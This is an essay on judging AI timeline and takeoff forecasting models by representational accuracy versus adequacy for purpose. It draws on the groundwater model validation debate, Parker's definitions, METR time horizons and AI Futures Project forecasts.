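# Adequacy for purpose or truth: how to judge AI timeline and takeoff models

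## The question and the models it concerns

AI timeline models are numerical models that forecast when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff models forecast how fast it will improve after that. Modellers combine data on computing power, research staff and test results with considerable judgement, and usually produce a range of possible dates, with the most likely ones near the middle. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1990s about how to judge numerical models, often environmental ones, and much of their work also applies to these models.

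A recent case shows why AI timeline models are hard to judge. At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, released a new model that put the full automation of coding some three to five years later than its previous model had. Its forecasters then moved their dates earlier during 2026. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI able to take over all of AI research to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows the work by much. A government whose plans depended on the December dates would have to start again. This raises the question of what such a model is good for.

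### What a predictive model contains

A predictive model is a set of equations that turns present knowledge and guesses into a statement about the future. Its inputs are quantities the modeller supplies from outside the model, often year by year. Its parameters are fixed numbers that set how strongly one quantity affects another. The equations combine the inputs and parameters to produce the output, which is what the modeller wants to know.

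A small example is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Thomas Kwa wrote for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa's inputs are human research labour, which doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year, and computing power, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly later. There are eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. One equation gives the speed at which AI software improves, and a second converts the state of the technology into the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

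f = σ( v × [ log(C × S) − log E ] )

Here f is the automated share, C is computing power and S is software efficiency. E is the value of C × S at which AI can do half the tasks. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and v sets how steeply automation rises with capability.

The parameter v strongly affects how fast f rises. To raise f from 50% to 73%, C × S has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 4.5 and 67. Kwa's growth rates for early 2026 are 2.6-fold a year for computing power and fivefold for software, or 13-fold for the product. If that pace continued and nothing else in the model changed, the step from 50% to 73% would take seven months with 1/v at 1.5 and about twenty months with 1/v at 4.2.

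Each run of Kwa's model draws every parameter at random from its range. The median date (half the runs fall before it, half after) for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Kwa calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses". The spread of dates reflects uncertainty about the parameters but not about the equations, so more runs would not reveal an error in the equations.

Where modellers have data, they can calibrate a model instead of guessing, by adjusting its parameters until its output matches past data. A three-parameter model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 illustrates the extent to which calibration is possible. It tracks uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The forecasters subtract 1 from the uplift, so that no speedup counts as zero, and assume the remainder doubles at a steady interval. Daniel Kokotajlo,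 one of the group's forecasters, set present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift at which AI takes over coding entirely at 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months.

There are data on the first two of those numbers, but they conflict. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because of who had agreed to take part. Responses to an April 2026 staff survey at the AI company Anthropic averaged 4. Anthropic's surveys also suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong system, which would cut the 21 months to 15. Kokotajlo kept the longer figure, partly in deference to other researchers. The third number cannot yet be calibrated because nobody has observed an AI that takes over coding entirely.

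Such a model may produce a prediction, which states what will happen, or a projection, which states what would happen if certain conditions held. Climate scientists run their models under several scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions, and at most one of those scenarios will come true, so most of the results can only be projections. AI forecasters have been slower to make this distinction. The AI Futures Project conceded in August that it had not been clear whether its dates took into account the possibility of a government slowing AI down, and that some of its forecasters had assumed one thing while its documentation implied the other. Its dates are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

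The condition changes what would count as a mistake. If governments hold the leading companies back in 2027 and the forecast AI does not appear, the forecast has not failed, because its condition did not hold. That seems fair, but some conditions are looser. Kwa expects any reasonable timeline model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or somebody deliberately slows it. Kwa describes a wall as growth in computing power and staff slowing around 2030, no new breakthroughs in the design of AI systems, and companies finding nothing new worth spending on. But this covers a good part of what could make the forecast wrong.

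### Milestones and measures

A timeline model needs a definite milestone to forecast, and two recur in this literature. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a more capable AI that can fully automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues also describe this milestone as a choice, between relying on automated researchers alone and employing the world's best human researchers without AI.

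Companies are unlikely to face either choice in such a simple form, and someone will have to judge when an AI has crossed the threshold.

A timeline model covers the period up to AC or SAR, and a takeoff model covers the period after that milestone, usually from SAR to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. METR's small model covers only the first period because Kwa did not separate coding from research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project does separate them, and in its model most of the acceleration after AC depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

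Forecasters also need something they can measure today, and since 2025 the most popular choice has been the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to express what AI can do in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the AI system six times on each task, fits a logistic curve to the chance of success as human time rises, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

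A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. The AI typically finishes the ones it can do several times faster. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

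Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor can be much harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This ought to worry anyone who forecasts by extending a line through past doublings. Long time horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

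Even so, forecasts have depended a good deal on the time horizon. For the first version of its model, the AI Futures Project had to decide how long a horizon would amount to an Automated Coder (AC). Kokotajlo initially chose three years of human work, for tasks done with 80% success, then reduced it to one year in spring 2026 because a new Anthropic system had impressed him. The AI Futures Project explained at the time that this revision was one reason his median date for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

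These models also rely on effective compute, which is the computing power ("compute") used for training, scaled up to count improvements in software efficiency. It is the C × S of Kwa's equation. If a company trains with twice the computing power and its software needs half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. Showing that new software reaches the same ability with less computing power requires a test of ability, and different tests may give different answers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and adds that the idea of a single number for training compute that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

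### Two ways for a model to be good

One way to judge a model is to ask whether it represents its subject truly, or at least accurately, with a perfect and complete copy as the ideal. The philosopher Wendy Parker calls this standard representational accuracy. An evaluator applying it would ask whether automation really follows a logistic curve, whether the parameters have the values Kwa gives them, and how closely the output matches events. It is the natural standard, and probably what most people have in mind when they say that a forecast "turned out wrong". But nearly every model fails it, because modellers simplify on purpose. As Parker (2020) points out in *Model Evaluation*, they usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false.

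Parker prefers a second standard, adequacy for purpose. A model is a tool as well as a representation, and a tool should be judged by whether someone can do the job with it. To see how much difference a process makes, a modeller may even leave it out despite knowing it is at work, which serves the modeller's purpose but makes the model less accurate. Under this standard, an evaluator has to consider who uses the model and how, as well as how it compares with its subject.

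A representation can be adequate for a purpose without being accurate. Kukla (2024), in *Maps and the Epistemic Risks of Visual Representation*, calls the metro map of Washington, D.C. "wildly inaccurate", most obviously because it is nowhere near to scale. It is still an excellent map for metro riders, who can see at a glance the order of the stops and where to change trains. Someone who used it to walk across the city would soon be lost. Redrawing the lines with their true bends and distances would make the map more accurate but very likely worse for riders. *Maps, models, and representation*, a paper in the philosophy of science, defends the view that maps and models represent things in the same way, which supports comparing the two.

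Calling the metro map adequate tells a visitor very little without saying for whom or for what. A judgement of a timeline model likewise has to name the use, the user and the error that the user can tolerate. Parker's own examples include the tolerated error, such as predicting the power output of a particular set of wind turbines to a stated accuracy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept identical forecasts and still make different decisions, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

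How much the AI Futures Project's revisions matter depends on how much error a user can tolerate. An emergency-planning office that wants to know whether to prepare for SAR before 2030 can tolerate a median that is three years off, provided that an early arrival really is possible. A legislature that wants a safety rule to take effect six months before AC arrives needs a more accurate median. A claim that the AI Futures Model is adequate can therefore be checked against evidence only if it specifies the decision and the tolerable error, as in "The AI Futures Model is adequate for the planning office's decision, give or take three years." That claim could be true even if the same claim about the legislature's decision is false.

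## Why a model of an open system cannot be shown to be true

The idea of adequacy for purpose owes much to a dispute about groundwater models. By the early 1990s, American agencies were using numerical models to forecast how groundwater and the waste dissolved in it would move. The most contentious forecasts concerned Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government proposed to bury high-level nuclear waste. The agencies had legal reasons to vouch for their models. In a 1986 case about emission limits for power plants, a federal appeals court had found the government liable because it had not tried to find out whether its model was reliable. Claims to have "validated" a model became common, and the US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

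The hydrologists Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, called validation "a futile objective" and asked their colleagues to stop using the word. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), a historian of science, a philosopher and an earth scientist, developed the objection philosophically in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They concluded that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Some steps of their argument are stronger than others.

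### Open and closed systems

Oreskes and colleagues use "verify" in the strict sense of showing that a model is true, whereas engineers often mean only checking that a program calculates correctly. Oreskes and colleagues hold that truth can be proved only in a closed system, such as arithmetic, where the definitions settle everything that could affect the result. In an open system, something outside the description can change the outcome.

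Their example is a promise: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a colleague finds that the writer is out. The promise looks false until the colleague learns that the writer's mother has died. It was an honest statement of intent but incomplete, because it left out the circumstances that would override it.

A model of an open system cannot be shown to be true because statements about the world seldom hold exactly as stated. They depend on an unspoken condition, "other things being equal", and nobody can list all the other things. Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge this condition in a note, but they present the problem as a consequence of symbolic logic, which is not quite right. If "p entails q" holds and p is true, then q follows in any system.

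A groundwater model has this difficulty in every cell of its grid. Each cell may be kilometres across and needs a value for hydraulic conductivity, which measures how easily water passes through rock. Hydrologists usually measure conductivity on a much smaller scale and in a limited number of places, so they have to guess how those measurements relate to the large cells. Drilling more holes helps only up to a point, because closely spaced holes can change the properties of the rock, and perfect knowledge would require digging up the whole region.

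Some parts of a model are closed, and programmers may be able to prove that those parts work. MODFLOW, a widely used groundwater program, may well contain no detectable errors. But once a hydrologist enters numbers for a particular valley, the output also depends on those numbers, so it can be wrong even if the program is sound.

In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes later wrote that a model can be open in the modeller's choice of what to include, in its equations and in its inputs. Kwa's model of AI research is open in all three ways, because it merges coding with research taste, uses a logistic curve and assumes growth in research staff. In the 1994 article, Oreskes and colleagues remark that the same may "no doubt" be said of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. They do not argue the point, and they can hardly have been thinking of forecasts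 of AI progress. But such forecasts meet both of their conditions, because nobody fully understands how AI progress works and nobody has all the data the models need.

### What a test can establish

When a prediction does not match observations, the model's main hypothesis may still be true. The prediction also depends on further assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses, and any of them may be false.

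Oreskes illustrates this with Copernicus. If the Earth circles the Sun, the stars should appear to shift between summer and winter (stellar parallax). Astronomers looked for this shift, and many rejected the theory when they did not find it. But the stars were much farther away than they had assumed, so their instruments could not detect the shift. Modellers can also misread the data. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) recalls a case in which they spent two months re-analysing a model before finding that they had made this mistake and that the model was not at fault. So Oreskes and colleagues go too far when they write that a mismatch always shows the model to be faulty.

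They regard a passed test as the worse predicament, because several different models can pass the same test. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Groundwater offers a simple case. By Darcy's law, the flow of water through a given area of rock is

q = K × i

where K is the hydraulic conductivity and i is the slope of the water level. Suppose a hydrologist has measured water levels in wells and therefore knows i, but knows neither K nor q. A model with twice the conductivity and twice the flow gives exactly the same slope, so the water levels cannot show which model is right.

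Hunt, Fienen and White (2020), in *Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" after 30 years*, met this problem in a case where they knew the right answer. They rebuilt an idealised aquifer from a 1988 student exercise and tried to recover its properties from limited data. Water levels alone were not enough to determine these properties. Adding a single flow observation let modern methods overcome the calibration and forecasting problems that the 1988 study had reported. The model that fitted the data best still did not forecast best, because it had fitted them too closely.

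This qualifies the claim of Oreskes and colleagues that the available data always underdetermine a model's results, because the right measurement can sometimes rule out most rival models. The exercise was an easy test, however, because the aquifer was itself a model and could not behave in unexpected ways.

When no measurement can decide between models, scientists have to choose on other grounds, such as simplicity. For example, geologists could once explain the similar fossils found in Africa and South America equally well by continental drift or by land bridges that had joined the continents. Forecasters who fit curves to AI test results face much the same problem, because curves that fit past results equally well can give very different predictions.

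A model can also pass a test because its errors cancel. *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) circular, describes a 1965 model that forecast how far water levels would fall by 1982 in the Blue River Basin, a heavily irrigated part of Nebraska. The measured falls were roughly as large as forecast, but farmers had pumped far more water than the modellers had assumed. With the true pumping figures, the model would have forecast much larger falls than those that occurred. The modellers had apparently also set the aquifer's storage coefficient too low, which means they underestimated how much water the aquifer releases when its level drops. The two errors offset each other, so comparing forecast and measured water levels would not have revealed either.

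Inferring that a model is true because it matches the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which has the form "if p then q; q; therefore p". Suppose a writer promises a colleague to stay home and work on a paper if it rains. The colleague finds the writer at home working on the paper and concludes that it must be raining, but the weather may be sunny. In the same way, a true model would match the data, but a false one might too.

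Oreskes and colleagues therefore speak of confirmation, the partial support that a hypothesis gains when its consequences agree with observation. (Parker objects to talk of confirming a model at all, since modellers know that parts of it are false.) Probability theory shows how far this support goes:

odds of A against B after the match = odds before × P(match if A) / P(match if B)

If models A and B made the match equally likely, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them do not change. Both become more probable only relative to models that made the match less likely. Testing in varied conditions is therefore valuable, because models that agree in one setting may disagree in another.

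### Refitting and the groundwater record

Hydrologists commonly divide their data in two. They calibrate the model on the first part, compare its output with the second part, and call the comparison "verification". Oreskes and colleagues report that the match is usually unsatisfactory, and the modeller adjusts the parameters again. The second part has then been used for calibration too, which leaves no data to test the model against.

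They call the result "forced empirical adequacy", adapting a term from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that science need not aim at truth. On his view, scientists can accept a theory if it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true, including things nobody has observed yet. The theory may still be wrong about things that cannot be observed.

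Oreskes and colleagues allow that one could call a calibrated model empirically adequate in this sense. That seems too generous, because a fit to the data so far establishes nothing about future data. Their more important point is that the fit is "forced". A fit is evidence for a theory when it follows from what the theory implies, but a fit reached by adjustment could have been reached with a wrong model too, given enough adjustable parameters.

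Refitting is still sensible, and a modeller who ignored new data would usually do worse. But when the modeller has had to refit the model after every surprise, a good fit gives little assurance about the next one. Kokotajlo similarly revised the time horizon required for an Automated Coder, although he had no measured mismatch to correct.

Hydrologists can check a calibrated model years later by comparing its forecast with what happened, which they call a post-audit. Oreskes and colleagues cite a 1992 review of five post-audits, in which none of the models had accurately predicted the future. Typically, the modellers had either misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in conditions. Several had calibrated their models on records too short to show the range of conditions that could arise.

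One post-audit they cite, Konikow's *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model* (1986), tested a model of two river basins in central Arizona. Modellers had calibrated it on data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to forecast changes in water level over the next ten years. Compared with measurements from 77 wells, the predicted falls were too large by 73 feet (22 metres) on average, with a standard deviation of 47 feet.

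A large error in the assumed pumping could explain the average error in water level but not the whole pattern, because the errors in water level did not fall in the same places as the errors in pumping. Konikow suspected other faults, such as treating a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional and ignoring the sinking of the land. Future pumping depends on human decisions, which a groundwater model takes as given, much as Kwa's model does with the growth of computing power. Forty years of good data on the aquifer did not help the modellers predict those decisions.

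Five studies is a small sample, and Oreskes and colleagues do not say how close a forecast had to come to count as accurate. Some models have done better since. *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions*, a later Danish study, found that a model had closely predicted how much water operators would have to pump out to lower a shallow water table. So the record shows that a good fit to the past does not guarantee a good forecast, but not that such forecasts are always bad.

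### What the critics think models are for

Oreskes and colleagues still see models as useful, mainly for guiding further study, a value they call heuristic. By changing a parameter's value and seeing what happens, a modeller can learn which measurements are worth making. In Kwa's model, for example, v strongly affects the pace of automation, so researchers have good reason to try to measure it.

They also recommend using models to challenge what people already believe, because a model can easily reinforce a bias. Scientists should be suspicious, they write, when asked to validate a predetermined result. They thought the language of the field encouraged such requests, and they remark in a note that they had never seen the sentence "the empirical data invalidate this model" in a paper. They would rather have modellers grade performance as excellent, good, fair or poor.

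Oreskes later warned that including more of the real processes makes a model more realistic, but each addition brings a parameter that someone has to estimate. A 1973 analysis of ecological models found that as the number of variables grew, the bias from any single one shrank, but measurement errors accumulated and made the output more uncertain. By this reasoning, the extra parameters in the AI Futures Project's model don't necessarily make it better than Kwa's simpler one, although they may make it more persuasive. Oreskes accepts what-if scenarios, including best and worst cases, as useful for comparing courses of action, but argues that long-range predictions of a single definite outcome are likely to be wrong and may damage the credibility of those who make them.

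The effort to replace the old vocabulary had some success. In February 1993 USGS told its staff, in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04*, to adopt the terms that Konikow and Bredehoeft had proposed, such as "model evaluation" and "history matching". Oreskes made the same case in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models* (1998), writing that "calling a model validated does not make it valid". The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later found the 1994 argument persuasive and also used "evaluation".

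### Does the argument prove too much?

By this reasoning, no science is verified. Oreskes and colleagues accept this, writing that no general statement about nature can be certain, however much data supports it. But then the argument applies as much to the conservation of mass, which engineers rely on every day, as to a forecast for a nuclear waste site. It therefore doesn't help an official decide which claims to trust.

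The French hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues had already made a similar reply to Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) reviews the exchange. De Marsily's group argued that groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass, which nobody seriously doubts, and on Darcy's law, which works in a huge number of cases. The uncertain parts are the shape of the aquifer and the values of the parameters. Testing a model on data not used to calibrate it can increase confidence in those parts, and the group asked for nothing more. Oreskes and colleagues called this attitude "commendably honest", but pointed out that the public would react very differently to it than to claims about verified models.

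De Marsily's group seems to be right about the logic. Since no empirical claim is proven, the lack of proof is no special reason to distrust numerical models. The stronger reasons are specific to the models in question, which have many adjustable parameters, too few observations to determine them, and forecasts that extend decades past the data. Oreskes relied more on such reasons in the later essay, which argues that most successful predictions in science have concerned short, repetitive processes with few variables, and that scientists usually achieved them only after correcting earlier failures.

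A weather forecaster learns within a day or two whether a forecast was right, and can try again. The Blue River modellers had to wait seventeen years to check theirs. Forecasters of the first AI that can take over all of AI research will see the event happen once at most, so they cannot use the result to improve a later forecast of it.

### Validation as meeting a standard, and who sets it

Rykiel, an ecological modeller, thought the whole dispute came from a misuse of the word "validation". In engineering, validating a model means showing that it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, not that it is true or even the best available. The modeller has to state the model's purpose, the criteria it must meet, and the context in which it is supposed to work. For instance, a model of the vegetation on Mount St Helens might assume that the volcano does not erupt. If the model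 passes its tests, it is valid under that assumption, and an eruption would not refute it.

Under this definition, a model with the wrong mechanism can be valid. Rykiel follows the ecologist Hal Caswell, who argued in 1976 that scientists could validate a model as a predictor while refuting it as a theory. Engineers use imperfect models to build devices that work, which Rykiel takes as evidence that validation is possible. To avoid misleading the public, modellers should explain what the technical term means instead of dropping it.

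Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, had already rejected this last suggestion, arguing that the public has its own understanding of "valid" whatever caveats modellers attach. How officials read the word is an empirical question. The evidence offered in 1994 was the experience of Konikow and Bredehoeft, who had dealt with many officials and found that they typically took a validated model to be essentially true.

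If "validated" means only "meets the stated criteria", someone has to choose the criteria. Oreskes and colleagues had raised this difficulty two years before Rykiel published, in reply to similar earlier proposals. The hydrologist Chin-Fu Tsang had suggested that where a model could not meet a performance criterion, modellers might change the criterion to something "more plausible yet still acceptable". Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is plausible and acceptable. Researchers writing for Sandia National Laboratories had proposed that a model of a waste site need only be adequate for a given purpose, in this case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues answered that this assumes the regulations are themselves adequate.

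Rykiel admits to having no full answer. For now, the best modellers can do is state their criteria and let the user judge whether those criteria are adequate. In the longer run the field would need a convention, and Rykiel proposes that, for the most important variables, the model's output should fall within the 95% confidence interval 75% of the time. The 75% is arbitrary, like the customary 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, to which Rykiel compares such conventions. Letting the user judge works well enough when the user would suffer the consequences of a mistake. At a nuclear waste site, the user is a government agency, but many of the consequences would fall on people who live nearby or who will live there in several thousand years.

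Validation in Rykiel's sense is still possible, but a validated model is only as trustworthy as the criteria it met. The grades that Oreskes and colleagues prefer have the same weakness, because someone has to decide how close a fit counts as "good". Stating the purpose, the criteria and the context in advance lets other people dispute them. The Sandia researchers had said openly that their standard was compliance with the regulations, so their critics could ask whether the regulations were good enough.

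## What it means for a model to be adequate for a purpose

Rykiel, like most people who wanted to judge models by their purpose, wrote little about what makes a model adequate. Parker gave definitions in 2020, starting from an objection to Oreskes and colleagues' view that models can be partially confirmed. If modellers know from the outset that their model is false as a description of the world, successful tests can't confirm it, because a hypothesis that starts with odds of zero still has odds of zero however many tests it passes.

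Talk of confirming a model can also mislead its users. If they think a good match supports the whole model, they may trust its other results too. An agency might trust a groundwater model's estimate of how fast dissolved waste will travel because the model reproduces water levels, even though simplifications that don't hurt its accuracy on water levels may badly distort its predictions about waste. Oreskes and colleagues wanted to curb this kind of overconfidence, but Parker thinks their own vocabulary can encourage it.

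Parker proposes that evaluators test narrower claims than whether the whole model is true. They can test whether the model resembles its target in a stated respect, whether a doubtful equation is roughly right, or whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Someone about to use the model will care most about adequacy. The claim that a model is adequate for a purpose may well be true even though the model is not, so evidence can confirm that claim in the ordinary way.

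### Parker's definitions

Parker uses "purpose" to mean a goal, usually to learn something, for instance by predicting or explaining it. When the goal is practical, such as protecting a town from floods, the model usually helps by supplying knowledge people can use to reach it. People often state their goals vaguely. "Forecasting when AI will automate AI research" could mean naming the year, getting within three years of it, or giving a well-founded probability. An evaluator has to settle which one is meant before judging any model.

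Parker defines adequacy both for a single use and for a type of use. A model is adequate for a purpose in a particular instance if and only if using it in that instance achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate for that purpose in that instance, even if the same scientist, using it in a similar way, often went wrong about other changes in the climate.

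A model can be adequate for a purpose by luck. If a forecaster picks a model's parameters at random, and the first AI that can take over all of AI research arrives in the year the model predicted, then the model was adequate for predicting that year. But nobody could have known this beforehand, and the success gives little reason to trust the next forecast.

The definition for a type of use, which Parker also calls a context, is more demanding. M is adequate for P in context C if and only if people who use M in that kind of way and setting are very likely to achieve P. With t as the probability that counts as "very likely", this becomes:

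M is adequate for P in C if and only if Pr(user achieves P | user uses M in C) ≥ t

If a model would lead its users to the right answer on almost every one of many different occasions, their success is very probably due to some feature of the model rather than luck. The definition also concerns what would happen if the model were used, so a model for simulating a leak from a nuclear reactor can be adequate even if no reactor ever leaks.

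Parker does not fix t, because it may depend on how important the purpose is. Parker also does not commit to one reading of the probability, which could be, for example, the frequency of success in an imagined long series of similar uses, or a tendency of the whole set-up to produce success. The choice matters little for a model that forecasters run through every hurricane season, since they have plenty of real uses to count. But a government may consult a timeline model only once or twice before superhuman AI researchers arrive, so it would have to imagine the series, perhaps as all the ways AI research could go that are consistent with what people know now. Two evaluators could imagine that series differently, and so disagree about whether the model is adequate, without either making an obvious mistake.

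Adequacy is all or nothing, but fitness comes in degrees. A model is fit for a purpose if and only if it is adequate for it. For purposes that people can achieve to a greater or lesser extent, the evaluator ranks the possible achievements from the least that would be acceptable to the most that anyone wants:

P = {Pmin, ..., Pmax}

A model is fitter for a purpose when it is adequate for a higher-ranked achievement. Parker's example is teaching world geography to high school students in Illinois. Suppose lessons with one model would almost always raise test scores by at least 5 points, and lessons with another by at least 12. If the minimum required is a gain of 3 points, both models are adequate, and the second is fitter. For a timeline model, the ranking might run from getting within ten years of the right date to within one year.

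### What has to fit together

Parker's main example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. A claim that this model is adequate involves five things, which the table lists along with the sort of change that could make the model inadequate even if its code stayed the same.

| | In the storm surge case | A change that could spoil the fit |
|---|---|---|
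| Target | The sea at particular places on the US coast | A new sea wall alters how water reaches those places |
| User | Operational forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center | An official without their training runs the model |
| Method | The forecasters' own procedure for generating predictions | They start from fewer observations |
| Circumstances | Working computers, and a climate like today's | The power fails, or the climate warms |
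| Goal | To predict whether the surge will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours | A town needs the exact height of the water |

Parker compares finding an adequate model to solving a problem. The goal sets the problem, and the target, user, method and circumstances limit what counts as a solution. Much of the philosophical literature on models had focused on how a model relates to its target, but Parker argues that a model can represent its target well and still be inadequate because it doesn't suit the user, method or circumstances.

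Parker describes a mathematical model meant to explain something. Its equations are very accurate, but so complex that its users cannot pick out the explanation. A simpler, less accurate model would do the job better. Parker also describes a physical model for teaching that is so sensitive that vibrations in the room stop it working.

A third model fails because of how it combines with the user's method. It contains an idealisation that amplifies errors in the starting conditions, which forecasters have to estimate from data. Suppose these errors double every twelve hours. An error of 10 centimetres in the starting water level would grow to 160 centimetres over a 48-hour forecast. Forecasters with much better measurements could use the same model successfully. So a modeller cannot always choose how to represent the target before considering the users, because the best representation may depend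 on what data they have.

Parker uses the example of a model that Haasnoot and colleagues built in 2014 to help the Dutch government protect the Rhine delta from floods and secure its fresh water through the end of this century. They wanted to screen and rank possible policies within a five-year programme, so the model had to run fast enough to test many of them. They also praised the model as transparent and easy to adapt, because they meant to explore the options with stakeholders. Lusk and Elliott (2022) explain in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* that the fast calculations made the model somewhat less accurate, which the modellers accepted as long as the errors were too small to change a decision.

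More than one model can usually meet these requirements. Parker imagines two scientists who want to know whether a new drug will relieve certain symptoms better than an existing one. One tests the new drug on animals, and the other simulates how its molecules bind to molecules involved in the disease. Both models could be adequate, although they have almost nothing in common.

### When adequacy depends on truth

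A model with false assumptions usually succeeds because it is right about something. Lusk and Elliott mention Newton's mechanics, which engineers still use to build bridges. Physicists have since replaced it with Einstein's theory, but at the speed of a car their predictions differ by less than one part in ten trillion. Newton's theory is adequate for building bridges because it is very nearly true of them.

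But a model can also be adequate because its errors cancel. An evaluator cannot tell from good predictions alone whether the errors in the contributing quantities are all small or whether large ones offset each other, as they apparently did in the Blue River Basin. For some purposes the difference does not matter.

A made-up flood model shows when it does. Suppose that flood damage D really depends on river flow r and sea level s like this:

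D = 2r + 3s

The modeller mistakenly swaps the two weights and uses D = 3r + 2s. In every year on record, r and s were equal, so the two formulas agree and no past data could reveal the error. The wrong model predicts damage perfectly as long as r and s stay equal. Then the sea starts to rise faster than the river, and in a later year r is 1 and s is 3. The true damage is 11, but the model predicts 9.

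A forecast outside past conditions usually needs the main causes to be roughly right, because errors that cancelled under the old conditions may not cancel under new ones. Parker includes "a climate like today's" among the circumstances of the surge model, so a user who wanted to forecast surges in a much warmer climate would need separate evidence. Some goals also require the right causes in themselves, as when a scientist wants a model to predict an event because it accounts for what actually brings the event about. A missing cause can also be enough to show that a model is inadequate. Some climate models, for example, have a "slab ocean", a layer of water with no internal movement. Nobody could use such a model to learn how the ocean's circulation will change as greenhouse gases build up, however well it reproduces past temperatures.

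Forecasts of how AI research will go once AI does most of it also go beyond past conditions. Computing power, research staff and software efficiency have all been growing at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the record how much each contributes. A timeline model could have those contributions wrong and still fit the past.

Ranking options can be less demanding. If eA and eB are the errors in the model's estimates for options A and B, then

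estimated gap between A and B = true gap + (eA − eB)

A model that overstates the damage by 100 million euros under every option still ranks the options correctly, because the errors cancel. More generally, a model ranks two options correctly whenever its errors for them differ by less than the true difference in damage. This helps explain why the Dutch modellers could accept a fast, rough model for screening policies.

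The errors cancel only if they are similar for all the options, which is doubtful when the options work through different causes. In the flood example, suppose one policy would lower the river level r by 1 and another would lower the sea level s by 1. The first would actually prevent 2 units of damage and the second 3, but the model gives 3 and 2, so it ranks the worse policy first. Rankings are therefore most reliable among variants of a single policy, such as dikes of different heights. A model used to compare limits on computing power with limits on research staff would need the relative weight of the two to be roughly right, even if nobody used it to predict a date.

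Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, ask why an acceptable theory must get the facts right, whether observable or theoretical. They argue that good theories have two other purposes, to help people understand the world and to help them manage it. This usefully corrects van Fraassen's standard, which requires a theory to be right even about observable matters that no user cares about. But a theory often has to get some facts right to help people manage the world. A government that used the flood model above to manage its delta would spend its money in the wrong place.

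### Objections to the standard

Some people may object that Parker's standard gives accuracy too little weight, because it seems to treat a model's running time or ease of use as equal in importance to how well it represents its target. They may expect that once computers are fast enough, only representation will matter, and the most faithful models will serve nearly every purpose. Parker agrees that faithful models are already desirable for many purposes. But people's ability to understand a complicated model will not grow with computing power, so some users may always do better with a simpler one. Scientists also have to reach their goals with the tools they have now, and a model that takes too long to run will stop them just as a wrong one would.

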